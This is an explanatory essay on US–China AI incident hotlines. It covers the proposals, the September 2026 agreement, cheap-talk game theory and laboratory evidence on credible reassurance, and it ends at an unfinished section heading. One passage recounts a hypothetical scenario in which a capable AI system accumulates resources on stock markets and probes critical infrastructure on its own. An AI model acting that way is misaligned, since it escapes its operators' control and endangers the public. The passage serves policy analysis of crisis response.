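# Skeptical arguments against AI crisis hotlines between states, and the replies to them

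## What an AI crisis hotline is and what its critics say

An AI crisis hotline, which some writers call an AI incident channel, is a standing, agreed means for one government to reach another quickly about a dangerous event involving artificial intelligence. The model is the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomatic messages travelled. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish such a channel, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

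Skeptics think such a line would achieve nothing or do damage. The strength of their case depends a good deal on the line's purpose, and proponents often have different purposes in mind.

### Three uses of a line between governments

A hotline lets two governments talk sooner after an event, but it cannot stop an accident. It saves time because the governments have already agreed who contacts whom and what equipment they will use.

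One use of an AI crisis hotline is crisis talk between leaders, or between people who can speak for them. The caller wants to know what the other side intended, so someone with authority has to answer, and the caller has to believe them. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a situation that worries a group of American and Chinese specialists, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and Washington or Beijing has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked.

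Notification requires less, only a message telling another state that an incident has happened or may affect it. A duty officer can send it as text without waking a president. The Soviet–American Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 provided for notification of accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches.

In routine exchange, which needs no emergency, officials and engineers meet on a schedule, compare how they test models, and agree on vocabulary. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted the US–China talks to be only a modest exchange of technical best practices, with no arms-control-style deal. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, likewise put methods for testing models for extreme risks at the top of the agenda.

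A hotline could fail in one of these uses and succeed in another. A defense ministry that refuses a phone call during a confrontation might still send a form about a malfunctioning program in a quiet week. So evidence about unanswered calls bears mainly on communication during a crisis, and applying it to the other uses requires a further argument.

### From the 2023 workshop to the IAPS design

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an early discussion of hotlines for modern AI systems, held at a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, usually without enforcement, that rivals take to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. The participants listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing as separate measures.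 They saw hotlines as a way to talk during a crisis. With AI, the caller may need to find out what caused an escalation as well as who, since a machine may have acted without anyone ordering it to. Incident sharing was more like airlines' pooling of near-miss reports, which helps others avoid the same failure. The participants could not settle which model behaviors would count as an "incident", or what would induce anyone to report one.

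The following June, Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, made the case to a policy audience in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). He asked for a line covering both civilian and military systems, and would accept the two governments using their existing lines if they explicitly agreed to discuss AI on them. He gave two scenarios. In the first, an American autonomous vehicle loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the vehicle's behavior is unintended. In the second, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a very capable system that is accumulating resources on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and calls Washington in the hope of stopping it together.

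Ruhl's proposal combines crisis talk with notification. He suggested an AI counterpart to the 1971 agreement, with clauses under which each country could tell the other about major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems before anything had gone wrong. The notification part is ambitious because governments would be disclosing their plans as well as their accidents.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a narrower channel. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh (2026) define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance degrades over months. Their examples include an autonomous system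 that malfunctions, a non-state actor who steals and spreads the weights of a leading model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a hijacked AI that attacks infrastructure in several countries.

Elmgren and Koh propose a bilateral, voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. It would carry only technical facts, and both sides would use it regularly outside emergencies. Civilian agencies would run it, because military contacts are the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. These agencies might be the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration in China. Elmgren and Koh favor this design partly because the existing lines are slow and lack people who understand AI. For example, the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defense ministries agreed on in 2008, needs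 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

The IAPS channel is for notification, with enough routine exchange to keep it working. It leaves out most of what people picture when they hear "hotline". Governments would use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to the other state, and Elmgren and Koh rule out arguments about attribution on the channel. Their outline doesn't resolve the difficulty that neither government may know, in the first hour of a serious incident, whether a state was behind it. That is when the experts in the AsiaOne report would most want somebody to call.

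A second IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published shortly before the September 2026 summit, put more weight on regular meetings. Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. They would leave military uses of AI in the physical world largely to adapted versions of existing defense channels.

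Politicians have tended to prefer the Cold War image. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing explicitly modeled on the Washington–Moscow link, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). It would allow rapid contact after a major malfunction or loss of control over an autonomous system. Her proposal is mostly about communication during a crisis, though it also covers notification.

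### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

The US proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent made the proposal to the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented it as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on AI chips were excluded. China did not respond publicly that weekend.

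Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed, from Wednesday to Friday. The White House published a fact sheet late on the Friday and the Chinese State Council issued its own version on the Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes both. They are nearly the same text, apart from these phrases:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
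|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House says both leaders agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government did not use the term in its English text, and neither did the state news agency Xinhua, whose *Urgent* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents". The two governments most likely mean the same thing and differ only over the label. But researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, and in that sense an "SI incident"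 would be much rarer than an "AI incident". Neither text defines its term, so an official who preferred not to report something could rely on the narrower meaning.

The first gap reporters noticed was that the fact sheet does not specify what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz adds that nobody knows what kinds of notification each side would give. The negotiators also had no ready-made threshold to borrow. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident should move from national handling to international coordination.

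The agreed sentence on the channel leaves several other things open:

- which office sends and receives messages, and whether it has to answer;
- whether military systems are included, and how a government would learn of an incident inside a private company;
- what the receiving government may do with the information;
- whether the line carries voice or text. IAPS has since recommended a standard text template. Voice has become a riskier choice than it once was: Shoker and colleagues were already warning in 2023 of AI fakes able to hold up their end of a live conversation.

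Even the hotline's function is uncertain. Bessent had asked for notification, while others likened the result to a "red telephone", which suggests leaders talking in a crisis. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She concludes that it should be compared with earlier confidence-building measures rather than judged as arms control. That seems right, though it sets a much lower standard, because a confidence-building measure can succeed without reducing the underlying danger.

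### Five skeptical claims

Skepticism about AI hotlines is easier to find in the writing of supporters than in that of declared opponents. Several of the claims below appear in print mainly as objections that a supporter raises in order to answer them.

The most general objection is that anything said on the line would be cheap talk, the game theorists' term for a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, binds nobody, and cannot be checked by the receiver. A government would call an incident an accident whether or not it had caused it on purpose, so the receiver would learn nothing. Lonergan states the premises of this argument but does not draw its conclusion. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a related concern about capacity, that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel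 rather than a process".

Critics also claim that the line would be useless in a crisis because China would not pick up. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from people who support a hotline. Ruhl concedes that the Chinese party-state has a history of ignoring such tools, Elmgren and Koh list unanswered calls going back to 1999, and Shoker and colleagues cite the Chinese military's refusal of a call during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023. These proponents have no motive to exaggerate the problem, so the pattern is hard to dispute, but they deny that it makes a new line pointless.

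Skeptics also fear giving intelligence to a rival, because an honest notification reveals something about what a system can do, how it failed, and how much its owner could detect. Singer, who favors talks, warns that they could inadvertently expose intellectual property or national security information, and he wants American officials to work closely with AI companies to prevent this. The Chinese side reportedly has the same fear. The 2023 workshop paper cites researchers who say that the Chinese military regards transparency as "disadvantageous".

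A worse possibility is that a government with something to hide could use the line to falsely reassure its rival and gain time. The closest argument from a named source is about treaties. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the free-market think tank R Street points out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, while countries that complied held back. R Street still supports crisis channels with China. It objects to binding agreements, which give the honest party a reason to disarm. A phone line doesn't, so it poses the same danger only if a message on it leads the receiver to relax its precautions.

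The last claim is that a hotline substitutes for harder agreements, because it gives leaders something to announce and the pressure for more goes away. Jeffrey Prescott came close to this in a piece on the Carnegie Endowment site, which had carried Singer's commentary in May. According to the piece's summary, Washington, Beijing and the AI industry chose "ceremony over action" at the summit, though his complaint was about the whole occasion, not the channel in particular. Some American conservatives and officials fear the opposite. R Street worries that talks will drift into binding limits, and Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Both camps expect the channel to affect what comes after it, but disagree about how. Cantwell put the hotline and mandatory safety standards into one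 plan, so she evidently does not see them as alternatives.

### Symbolic or counterproductive

If messages on the line are cheap talk, or if nobody answers, then the hotline is *symbolic*, meaning that it leaves the two countries about as safe as they would have been without it. Leaked secrets and successful lies would make it *counterproductive*, meaning that it does more harm than good. Substituting a hotline for a harder agreement counts as a harm only if the countries could have reached that agreement.

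Critics who call a hotline symbolic need to point to crises in which it existed and made no difference. This is hard to establish because, as Ruhl says, most crisis communications are classified and nobody can rerun history without the hotline. To show harm, they need a secret that a rival exploited, a false message that somebody acted on, or an agreement that negotiators dropped because they had a hotline instead. One good case would prove that harm is possible, but showing net harm requires weighing such cases against whatever the hotline prevented.

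The claims also conflict with each other. A receiver who believes none of the messages cannot be fooled by them, and a hotline that nobody answers reveals very little information. A critic can still hold several of the claims at once by applying them to different messages or different moments, but then has to specify which messages or moments each claim covers.

Proponents answer that the line costs little and is useful even without an emergency. Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel one of the lowest-cost instruments either government has. Ruhl treats China's record of ignoring calls as a reason to work harder on a "shared culture" of crisis communication, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the same point in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. On this view, officials who have drafted templates and run tests together know whom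 to call and what the other side's words mean.

The point about cost is a good answer to the charge of symbolism. If setting up a line takes a few officials and some equipment, a small chance that it helps in a disaster is enough to justify it. But the point doesn't answer the charge of harm, because that harm comes from what the rival learns or gets away with. Setting up the line may also require concessions. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China has sought them in return for joining earlier mechanisms, and think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk. The point about habits rests on the empirical assumption that contacts made in calm months will survive a confrontation. It also assumes that somebody uses the line in those months, but the September texts provide for a dialogue and a channel without connecting them.

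## When a reassuring message can be believed: game theory and experiments

Skeptics who dismiss a hotline as cheap talk have borrowed the term from economists, who are mostly less dismissive of talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that a speaker can have a reason to tell the truth even when talk is free, because the listener acts on what is said and those actions affect the speaker.

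Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who is applying to a firm with one job for able people and another for less able people. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability, and the firm can believe her without asking for a diploma. If the job for able people pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she says she is able even when she isn't, and the firm learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

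"It was an accident" usually fails this test, because an attacker who hopes to escape retaliation also wants its rival to believe it. The exception is an attacker who wants credit, because an attack meant to coerce a rival fails if the rival blames a software fault.

Talk can also fail even when both sides would gain from honesty. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well say anything, and then the listener is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. It is less absurd between two governments that have never agreed what an "incident" is, which gives some theoretical support to the proponents' interest in definitions and templates.

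### How much a biased sender will reveal

Most real cases lie between Sally's two situations, because the parties' interests overlap but don't match. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender in such cases reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. As interests diverge, the ranges become fewer and wider until the message conveys nothing.

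Suppose state A has had an AI incident whose severity could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. State B wants its response to match the severity, while A would like a response 0.1 milder than that. Exact figures won't work. A would shave 0.1 off, B would learn to add it back, A would shave off more, and soon nobody would believe the numbers. But a vague report can be honest. In the textbook version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants, A can credibly send two messages:

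- "Below 0.7", to which B responds at 0.35, the middle of that range.
- "Above 0.7", to which B responds at 0.85.

If an incident has severity 0.9, A wants a response of 0.8. Since 0.85 is much closer to that than 0.35, A admits that the incident is severe. The cutoff is 0.7 because at that severity A wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85. If A wanted a response only 0.05 below the severity, it could credibly use three grades. If it wanted one 0.25 or more below, it could not credibly grade incidents at all.

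So a notification form with a few broad grades of severity may convey about as much as a detailed one, because the receiver would discount the detail. The calculation also shows that how much "cheap talk" can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. When criminals steal a model and both countries are at risk, the gap between the interests of Washington and Beijing is probably small. When an AI system has just broken into a military network, the gap could easily be too large for any message to be believed.

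### A cyberattack that may have been an accident

Take that second case. An AI system belonging to A has attacked B's networks, and B thinks accident and intent equally likely. B can hold back or retaliate, with these payoffs:

| | It was an accident | A meant it |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back | 0 | −20 |
| B retaliates | −10 | −5 |

Let *p* be the chance that it was an accident. Holding back is worth −20(1 − *p*) on average, and retaliating is worth −10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which simplifies to −5 − 5*p*. Holding back is at least as good when 25*p* ≥ 15, or when *p* is at least 0.6. At 0.5, holding back is worth −10 and retaliating −7.5, so B retaliates.

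Now A calls on the hotline and says it was an accident. An A that had attacked on purpose would make the same call, so the chance stays at 0.5 and B retaliates anyway. This is the skeptics' argument in its simplest form, and it is correct given the assumptions.

Suppose instead that A sends evidence along with the call, such as logs of its engineers trying to shut the system down. A real accident always produces such evidence, and an attacker can fake it half the time. Out of 100 attacks like this one, 50 are accidents with real evidence and 25 are deliberate attacks with convincing fakes. So when B sees evidence, the chance of an accident is 50 in 75, or 2/3. Holding back is now worth about −6.7 and retaliating about −8.3, so B holds back.

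The evidence didn't have to be conclusive. If attackers can fake it with probability *f*, the chance that the event was an accident, once B has seen the evidence, is 1/(1 + *f*). This is at least 0.6 when *f* is at most 2/3, so evidence that an attacker could fake two times in three is still just good enough.

The same limit applies to words. If at least a third of attackers would rather take credit than deny responsibility, then at most two thirds of them say "accident", and a denial alone is enough to make B hold. Covert cyberattackers probably don't have that preference, but the example shows that the skeptics' conclusion depends on who the attackers are and what they want.

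Two of the example's assumptions favor the hotline. One is that B initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If B instead thinks only 30 percent of such attacks are accidents, evidence works only if attackers can fake it less than about 29 percent of the time. The other assumption is that an innocent A always has evidence to send. If A's engineers can produce convincing logs in time for only 60 percent of real accidents, the limit on faking falls from two thirds to 40 percent, and A suffers retaliation for the remaining accidents. A may also have the evidence but refuse to send it because it would show B how the system works.

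The numbers also give a theoretical reason to worry about deception. When fakes succeed half the time, B holds back after 25 of every 100 attacks that A meant, and each of these mistakes leaves B 15 points worse off than retaliating would have. But B also avoids 50 mistaken retaliations, each of which would have lost it 10 points, so it gains 125 points overall. If B believes that fakes succeed half the time but the true figure is nine in ten, it still saves 500 points by avoiding mistaken retaliations but loses 675 by sparing attackers. That leaves it 175 points worse off than it would have been without the evidence.

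A receiver who knows how easily a rival can fake evidence, and how often the rival attacks, does not lose on average by listening, but can lose by misjudging either. AI makes receivers more likely to misjudge how easily evidence can be faked, since forged logs, voices and video keep improving and an estimate from last year may be too low. A rival who learns that fakes work also has a reason to attack more often, which can leave even a well-informed receiver worse off than if the rival had no way to send fakes.

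### Why governments bluff

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of this problem between states. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Governments could look for it by telling each other how strong they are and what they would fight for, but Fearon argues that each knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting them.

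In Fearon's model, one state takes as much of a disputed good as it dares, and the other either accepts this or fights. The second state can announce in advance which interests it would fight over. If the announcement does not itself affect either state's payoff, the first state makes the same demand whatever it hears (setting aside equilibria in which it picks demands at random), and the risk of war is the same as it would be without communication. If some announcement led to a smaller demand, the second state would make it regardless of which interests it would really fight over, so the announcement would carry no information.

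In July 1914, the Russian Foreign Minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little difference. Three days earlier, the German Secretary of State, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon also describes how Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg avoided asking London pointed questions about what Britain would do, although he could have asked at any time. Such questions would have revealed how far Germany backed Austria's plans, which he was trying to hide.

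Fearon's result is about resolve, a government's willingness to fight, which nobody can inspect. A message about an AI incident is easier to check than one about intentions, because a malfunctioning AI system leaves logs, records of network traffic and a history of software changes, and some of this evidence is on the victim's own machines, where the sender can't edit it. That strengthens the case for a hotline, although checking the message may take longer than the crisis lasts.

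Fearon allows that words can become informative when they are costly. Governments can make them costly by mobilizing troops, signing alliances, or making public statements that would embarrass them at home if they proved false. A confidential hotline lets officials speak frankly, but its secrecy also means that nobody at home will punish a leader for lying. Costly signals can be dangerous too, since a mobilization that proves resolve can also start a war.

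Better information would not remove every reason to fight. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which two states can see a deal that suits both but neither can trust the other to keep it later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies both of his explanations to the race for superintelligent AI and argues that commitment is the larger danger. A state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful next year may attack now, even if the rival is honest today. If the essay is right, even a perfectly credible hotline would not reduce the largest risk.

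Gartzke (1999) raises a different objection to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that private information and reasons to bluff are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that what tips an individual crisis into war is close to random. This suggests that a single peaceful outcome or a single war after a hotline call proves very little about hotlines.

### Where free talk does help

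Fearon's two states are bargaining over something that both want, but free talk can achieve much more when both sides mainly want to avoid a disaster. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two countries that would each prefer that neither armed, though each would arm if it expected the other to. A few governments would arm regardless. Fear of those few makes nervous governments arm, fear of the nervous ones makes calmer governments arm, and under some conditions every government is certain to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the aggressive governments are rare enough, a round of free talk beforehand can cut the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

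In this model, governments are normal, fairly tough or very tough. The normal ones say "I am a dove" because they want the other side not to arm. The very tough ones say the same thing for the same reason, and then arm. Only the fairly tough ones say "I am a hawk". They want above all to match the other side's choice, so they accept a greater chance that it arms in return for knowing what it will do. The information comes from this admission. Free talk nearly abolishes arms races in the model, but the friendly message still comes from both the most peaceful and the most dangerous governments, so the receiver cannot tell which kind sent it.

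Baliga and Sjöström say that talk of this kind does not solve the problem if the cause is a faulty warning system, or if striking first brings a large advantage. Both conditions are plausible in an AI crisis. A statement of peaceful intent doesn't repair a sensor, though a notification that supplies the missing facts might help the person reading the sensor. Theorists also disagree about how widely the optimistic result applies. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) argue that their model, in which states can only talk and cannot send costly signals, supports the pessimists' view that mistrust persists.

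Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives another reason why words alone can change minds. In Fearon's model, a threatened state can only give in or fight, but real states can also build weapons, find allies or strike first. A threat may provoke any of these responses, so a government that is bluffing has some reason to keep quiet, which makes threats partly believable. The same danger can make a resolved state hide its intentions even when stating them would prevent a war. The argument supports diplomacy in general more than it supports reassurance, because a reassuring message provokes nobody, so a liar risks little by sending it.

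In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling started from a different problem. Two rivals who both want to limit a fight still have to recognize the same limit. Without talking, they can choose a conspicuous one, such as a river or a border, just as people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place pick Grand Central Station. On this view, rivals need to communicate even when they distrust each other, because both lose if they settle on different limits.

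Farrell and Rabin accept the problem but are surprised that so many writers stress solving it without communication. In their version, two friends want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the station. The station is the obvious meeting place, and meeting there gives each a payoff of 1. If one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", each gets 3. The message is self-signaling and also *self-committing*, which means that if the listener believes it, the speaker wants to carry it out.

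Cyber operations have few obvious stopping points. Two governments could stop after disconnecting one system, or after suspending all automated operations for six hours, and neither point stands out. A caller can propose one of these, and the proposal is believable to the extent that each side prefers calm as long as the other stays calm. It would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Much of the disagreement about hotlines is over which of these games the governments are in. Skeptics tend to imagine an attacker with an excuse, while proponents tend to imagine two frightened governments looking for a way to stop.

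A reassuring message is more believable when somebody can check it later. Suppose an attacker gains 15 by lying to escape retaliation, and the victim has an even chance of discovering the truth within a year. Lying is then worthwhile unless discovery would mean a loss of more than 30 for the attacker. The loss might be that large in routine dealings, because a government that expects to send dozens of notifications has a reputation to protect. Fearon himself notes that his result changes when states meet often enough in similar situations. Credibility next year matters much less to a government in a confrontation that it expects to settle matters for a generation. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats communication where lying is possible but carries a penalty as a separate case from both talk with no such penalty and disclosure that nobody can falsify.

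A message can also be worth sending because it starts an inquiry. In Baliga and Sjostrom's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), a small country's statements alone can trigger inspections when these are most valuable to a large one. In an AI incident, a call would likewise invite B to look at the evidence rather than to accept or reject a claim. It would also help B to hear from more than one source, perhaps the company that built the system as well as the ministry. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) confirmed in the laboratory that a receiver can learn more from two senders than from one, even when neither fully shares the receiver's interests. This depended on each sender having reason to be honest about some part of the question, and a company that answers to the same government as the ministry might have no such reason.

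### Reassurance that costs something

If words alone are not convincing, a government can reassure its rival by doing something that a hostile government would not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that this works when trustworthy states are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Both kinds lose if the other side exploits them, but an untrustworthy state loses more by showing restraint because it also gives up its own chance to exploit.

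A cooperative gesture is reassuring only if the stakes are neither too low nor too high. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain this with Kydd's two-round model, in which each state decides whether to cooperate on a first issue and then on a more important one. If the first issue is trivial, hostile states also cooperate on it so that they can gain more on the second. If it is very important, even friendly states are afraid to cooperate first. Between these extremes, only friendly states cooperate, so cooperation shows that a state is friendly. Kydd showed that this middle range exists however little trust there is at the start, though with less trust the first step has to be smaller.

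On an AI hotline, a gesture of the right size might be letting the other side's engineers examine a system that failed, or suspending a program while both sides investigate. Either gesture has drawbacks even for an innocent government, since an inspection, for example, may show a rival its best technology. A message can be persuasive for the same reason it harms its sender, so a government that fears leaks will tend to prefer safe messages that prove little.

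The model also gives a stronger reason to expect deceptive reassurance than the single cyberattack did. A hostile state can report its small incidents honestly for years, giving up little, because it expects to exploit the resulting trust on one large occasion. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain as an example of a government signing an agreement it did not intend to keep. Good conduct on minor matters is therefore weaker evidence about a major crisis than it seems, and proponents who want to build trust through routine use of the line need those exchanges to involve some real risk or sacrifice.

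### What people do in the laboratory

Players in experiments are both more honest and more gullible than these models predict. In tests of Crawford and Sobel's theory, a sender privately sees a number and sends a message to a receiver, whose action determines what both earn. The sender typically has a reason to exaggerate. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that less information got through as the players' interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But senders consistently revealed more of the truth than predicted, even though average earnings were close to the prediction. A replication with Taiwanese subjects, *Cheap Talk Games*, also found that senders revealed more than predicted, though behavior was closer to the theory when the number had three possible values rather than five. Some of this apparent honesty may have come from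 players' confusion about the game.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of experiments with these games and finds that senders mostly add something to the true number instead of using the vague ranges that Crawford and Sobel described. A receiver who knows this habit can subtract the added amount and learn more than the theory allows.

Groseclose (2021) reanalysed Cai and Wang's data and found that in every version of the experiment, receivers' choices shifted on average in the direction the senders wanted. On a scale from 0, where a sender cannot fool the receiver at all, to 1, the result was about 0.32. Fully rational receivers would have discounted the senders' bias. The experiment therefore supports both those who think an honest message will be believed and those who fear that a dishonest one will be.

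Coordination games are closer to the situation of the two frightened governments. Charness (2000) tested such games in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates, who earned about ten dollars each. In his main game, two players earned 90 points each if both cooperated and 70 each if neither did. A player who cooperated alone got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, while the partner got 80. Each player therefore wanted the partner to cooperate, whatever they planned to do themselves, and the game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that this would make a promise to cooperate worthless.

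In each round, one player ticked an unenforceable one-line statement of intention on a form, and then both players chose whether to cooperate. The statement raised the rate of mutual cooperation from between 13 and 21 percent to 86 percent.

Two variations show its limits. In the first, Charness turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player could earn 120 by betraying a cooperator. Senders still promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of all choices were cooperative, and hardly anybody believed the promises. In the second, he kept the original game but made senders choose their action before writing the message. The results were not dramatically different from those with no message.

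Arguments about hotlines should give that last result more attention. A promise made before the action, such as "we will keep our systems offline for six hours if you do", resembles the version in which talk worked, while an explanation given afterwards, such as "we did not attack you on purpose", resembles the version in which talk mostly failed. If the laboratory results apply to hotlines, the line would be more useful for agreeing on what each side will do over the next few hours than for explaining what has already happened.

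Earlier experiments that Charness describes suggest that letting both players speak helps. Cooper and colleagues (1992) used a coordination game in which a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by misleading the other. Players reached the best outcome in 0 percent of cases without messages, 53 percent when one player could send a message and 90 percent when both could. When Clark and colleagues (1997) gave players something to gain by misleading each other, two-way messages helped less. Players announced cooperation 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when there were no messages.

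*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, by Duffy and Feltovich, fits this pattern. In their experiment, some players heard a partner's message and others saw what the partner had done in the previous round. Messages were more useful in games where the partner had no reason to lie, and past actions were more useful where the partner had a reason to. In an experiment that Frechette (2017) presented, senders gave more information, and receivers responded to it more, when the information was verifiable.

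The results are more encouraging when people can hold whole conversations. David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010) each pooled decades of experiments on social dilemmas, which include the prisoner's dilemma and its versions for larger groups, and both found that letting people communicate raised cooperation substantially. The medium most likely explains the apparent conflict with Charness's 10 percent. Balliet found a much weaker effect for written messages than for face-to-face talk, and a person who has talked with the others may feel bound by a promise in a way that a stranger ticking a box doesn't. Farrell and Rabin add that many people in these experiments seem to want to cooperate if the other person does, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. An AI incident channel that carries text between duty officers would be closer to ticking a box than to talking face to face.

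Yoder and Haynes tested costly reassurance by having 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the two-round game described above for real money, with randomly assigned roles. Friendly players earned most when both sides cooperated, and hostile players earned most by exploiting a cooperator. Each player knew the chance of facing a friendly partner (one in three, one in two or two in three) but not which kind the partner was. The experimenters also varied the stakes of the first round, from one-fifth to twice those of the second round.

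Cooperative gestures carried more information when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60 percent of them came from friendly players at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But pairs of friendly players often failed to cooperate. The theory predicted that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Even under the best combination, they did so 54 percent of the time. When initial trust was low, they ended in needless conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time even at middling stakes. Many players had assumed the worst, and they correctly guessed what kind of player they faced 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had risked cooperating.

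That experiment shows that an honest signal can fail because the receiver is too frightened, even when the sender gives up a lot to send it. A skeptic can take this as a reason to expect little from signals that require less sacrifice. A proponent can reply that people who mistakenly assume the worst are exactly the people who need more information. The players could not talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hotline would have helped the friendly pairs.

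### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes defend their use of students by arguing that if officials reason better than undergraduates, they should follow the model more closely. The finding that costlier signals have more influence should then hold for officials too. By the same argument, the failure rates might be lower among officials, and Yoder and Haynes accept that this weakens their more pessimistic results. They also mention an experiment by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) in which military officers and students made different choices and handled information and uncertainty differently.

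The low stakes in these experiments are a larger problem than the use of students as subjects. A student who wrongly trusts a stranger loses a dollar and plays again, usually with somebody else, while a leader who wrongly trusts a rival may lose a war or an office, and has a long history with that rival. It isn't obvious whether these differences make reassuring messages between leaders more or less believable, because high stakes make lying more tempting but also make both sides more afraid of a mistake.

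Laboratory players also start with knowledge that governments lack. The experimenter tells them the payoffs, the possible actions and often the odds of meeting a hostile partner. In the cyberattack example, B had to know how often an attacker could fake the evidence, but a real government has no experimenter to tell it. In every experiment above, the sender also knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. After an AI incident, the sender may not know what its own system did or why, so a ministry calling in the first hour may sincerely report an accident and be wrong.

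A student in an experiment also reads the message alone, at once, and in a language everybody in the room shares. In a government, somebody has to receive the call, translate it, decide it is important, and take it to a person who can order or stop a retaliation.

A closer test would be a wargame in which experienced officials handle an ambiguous AI incident and a random half of the teams have a line to their rivals. The experimenters would need to vary whether the incident was an accident, because a line that calms everyone would look successful if none of the attacks were deliberate. They would also have to let teams choose not to answer calls.

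## How the Moscow–Washington and India–Pakistan hotlines were used

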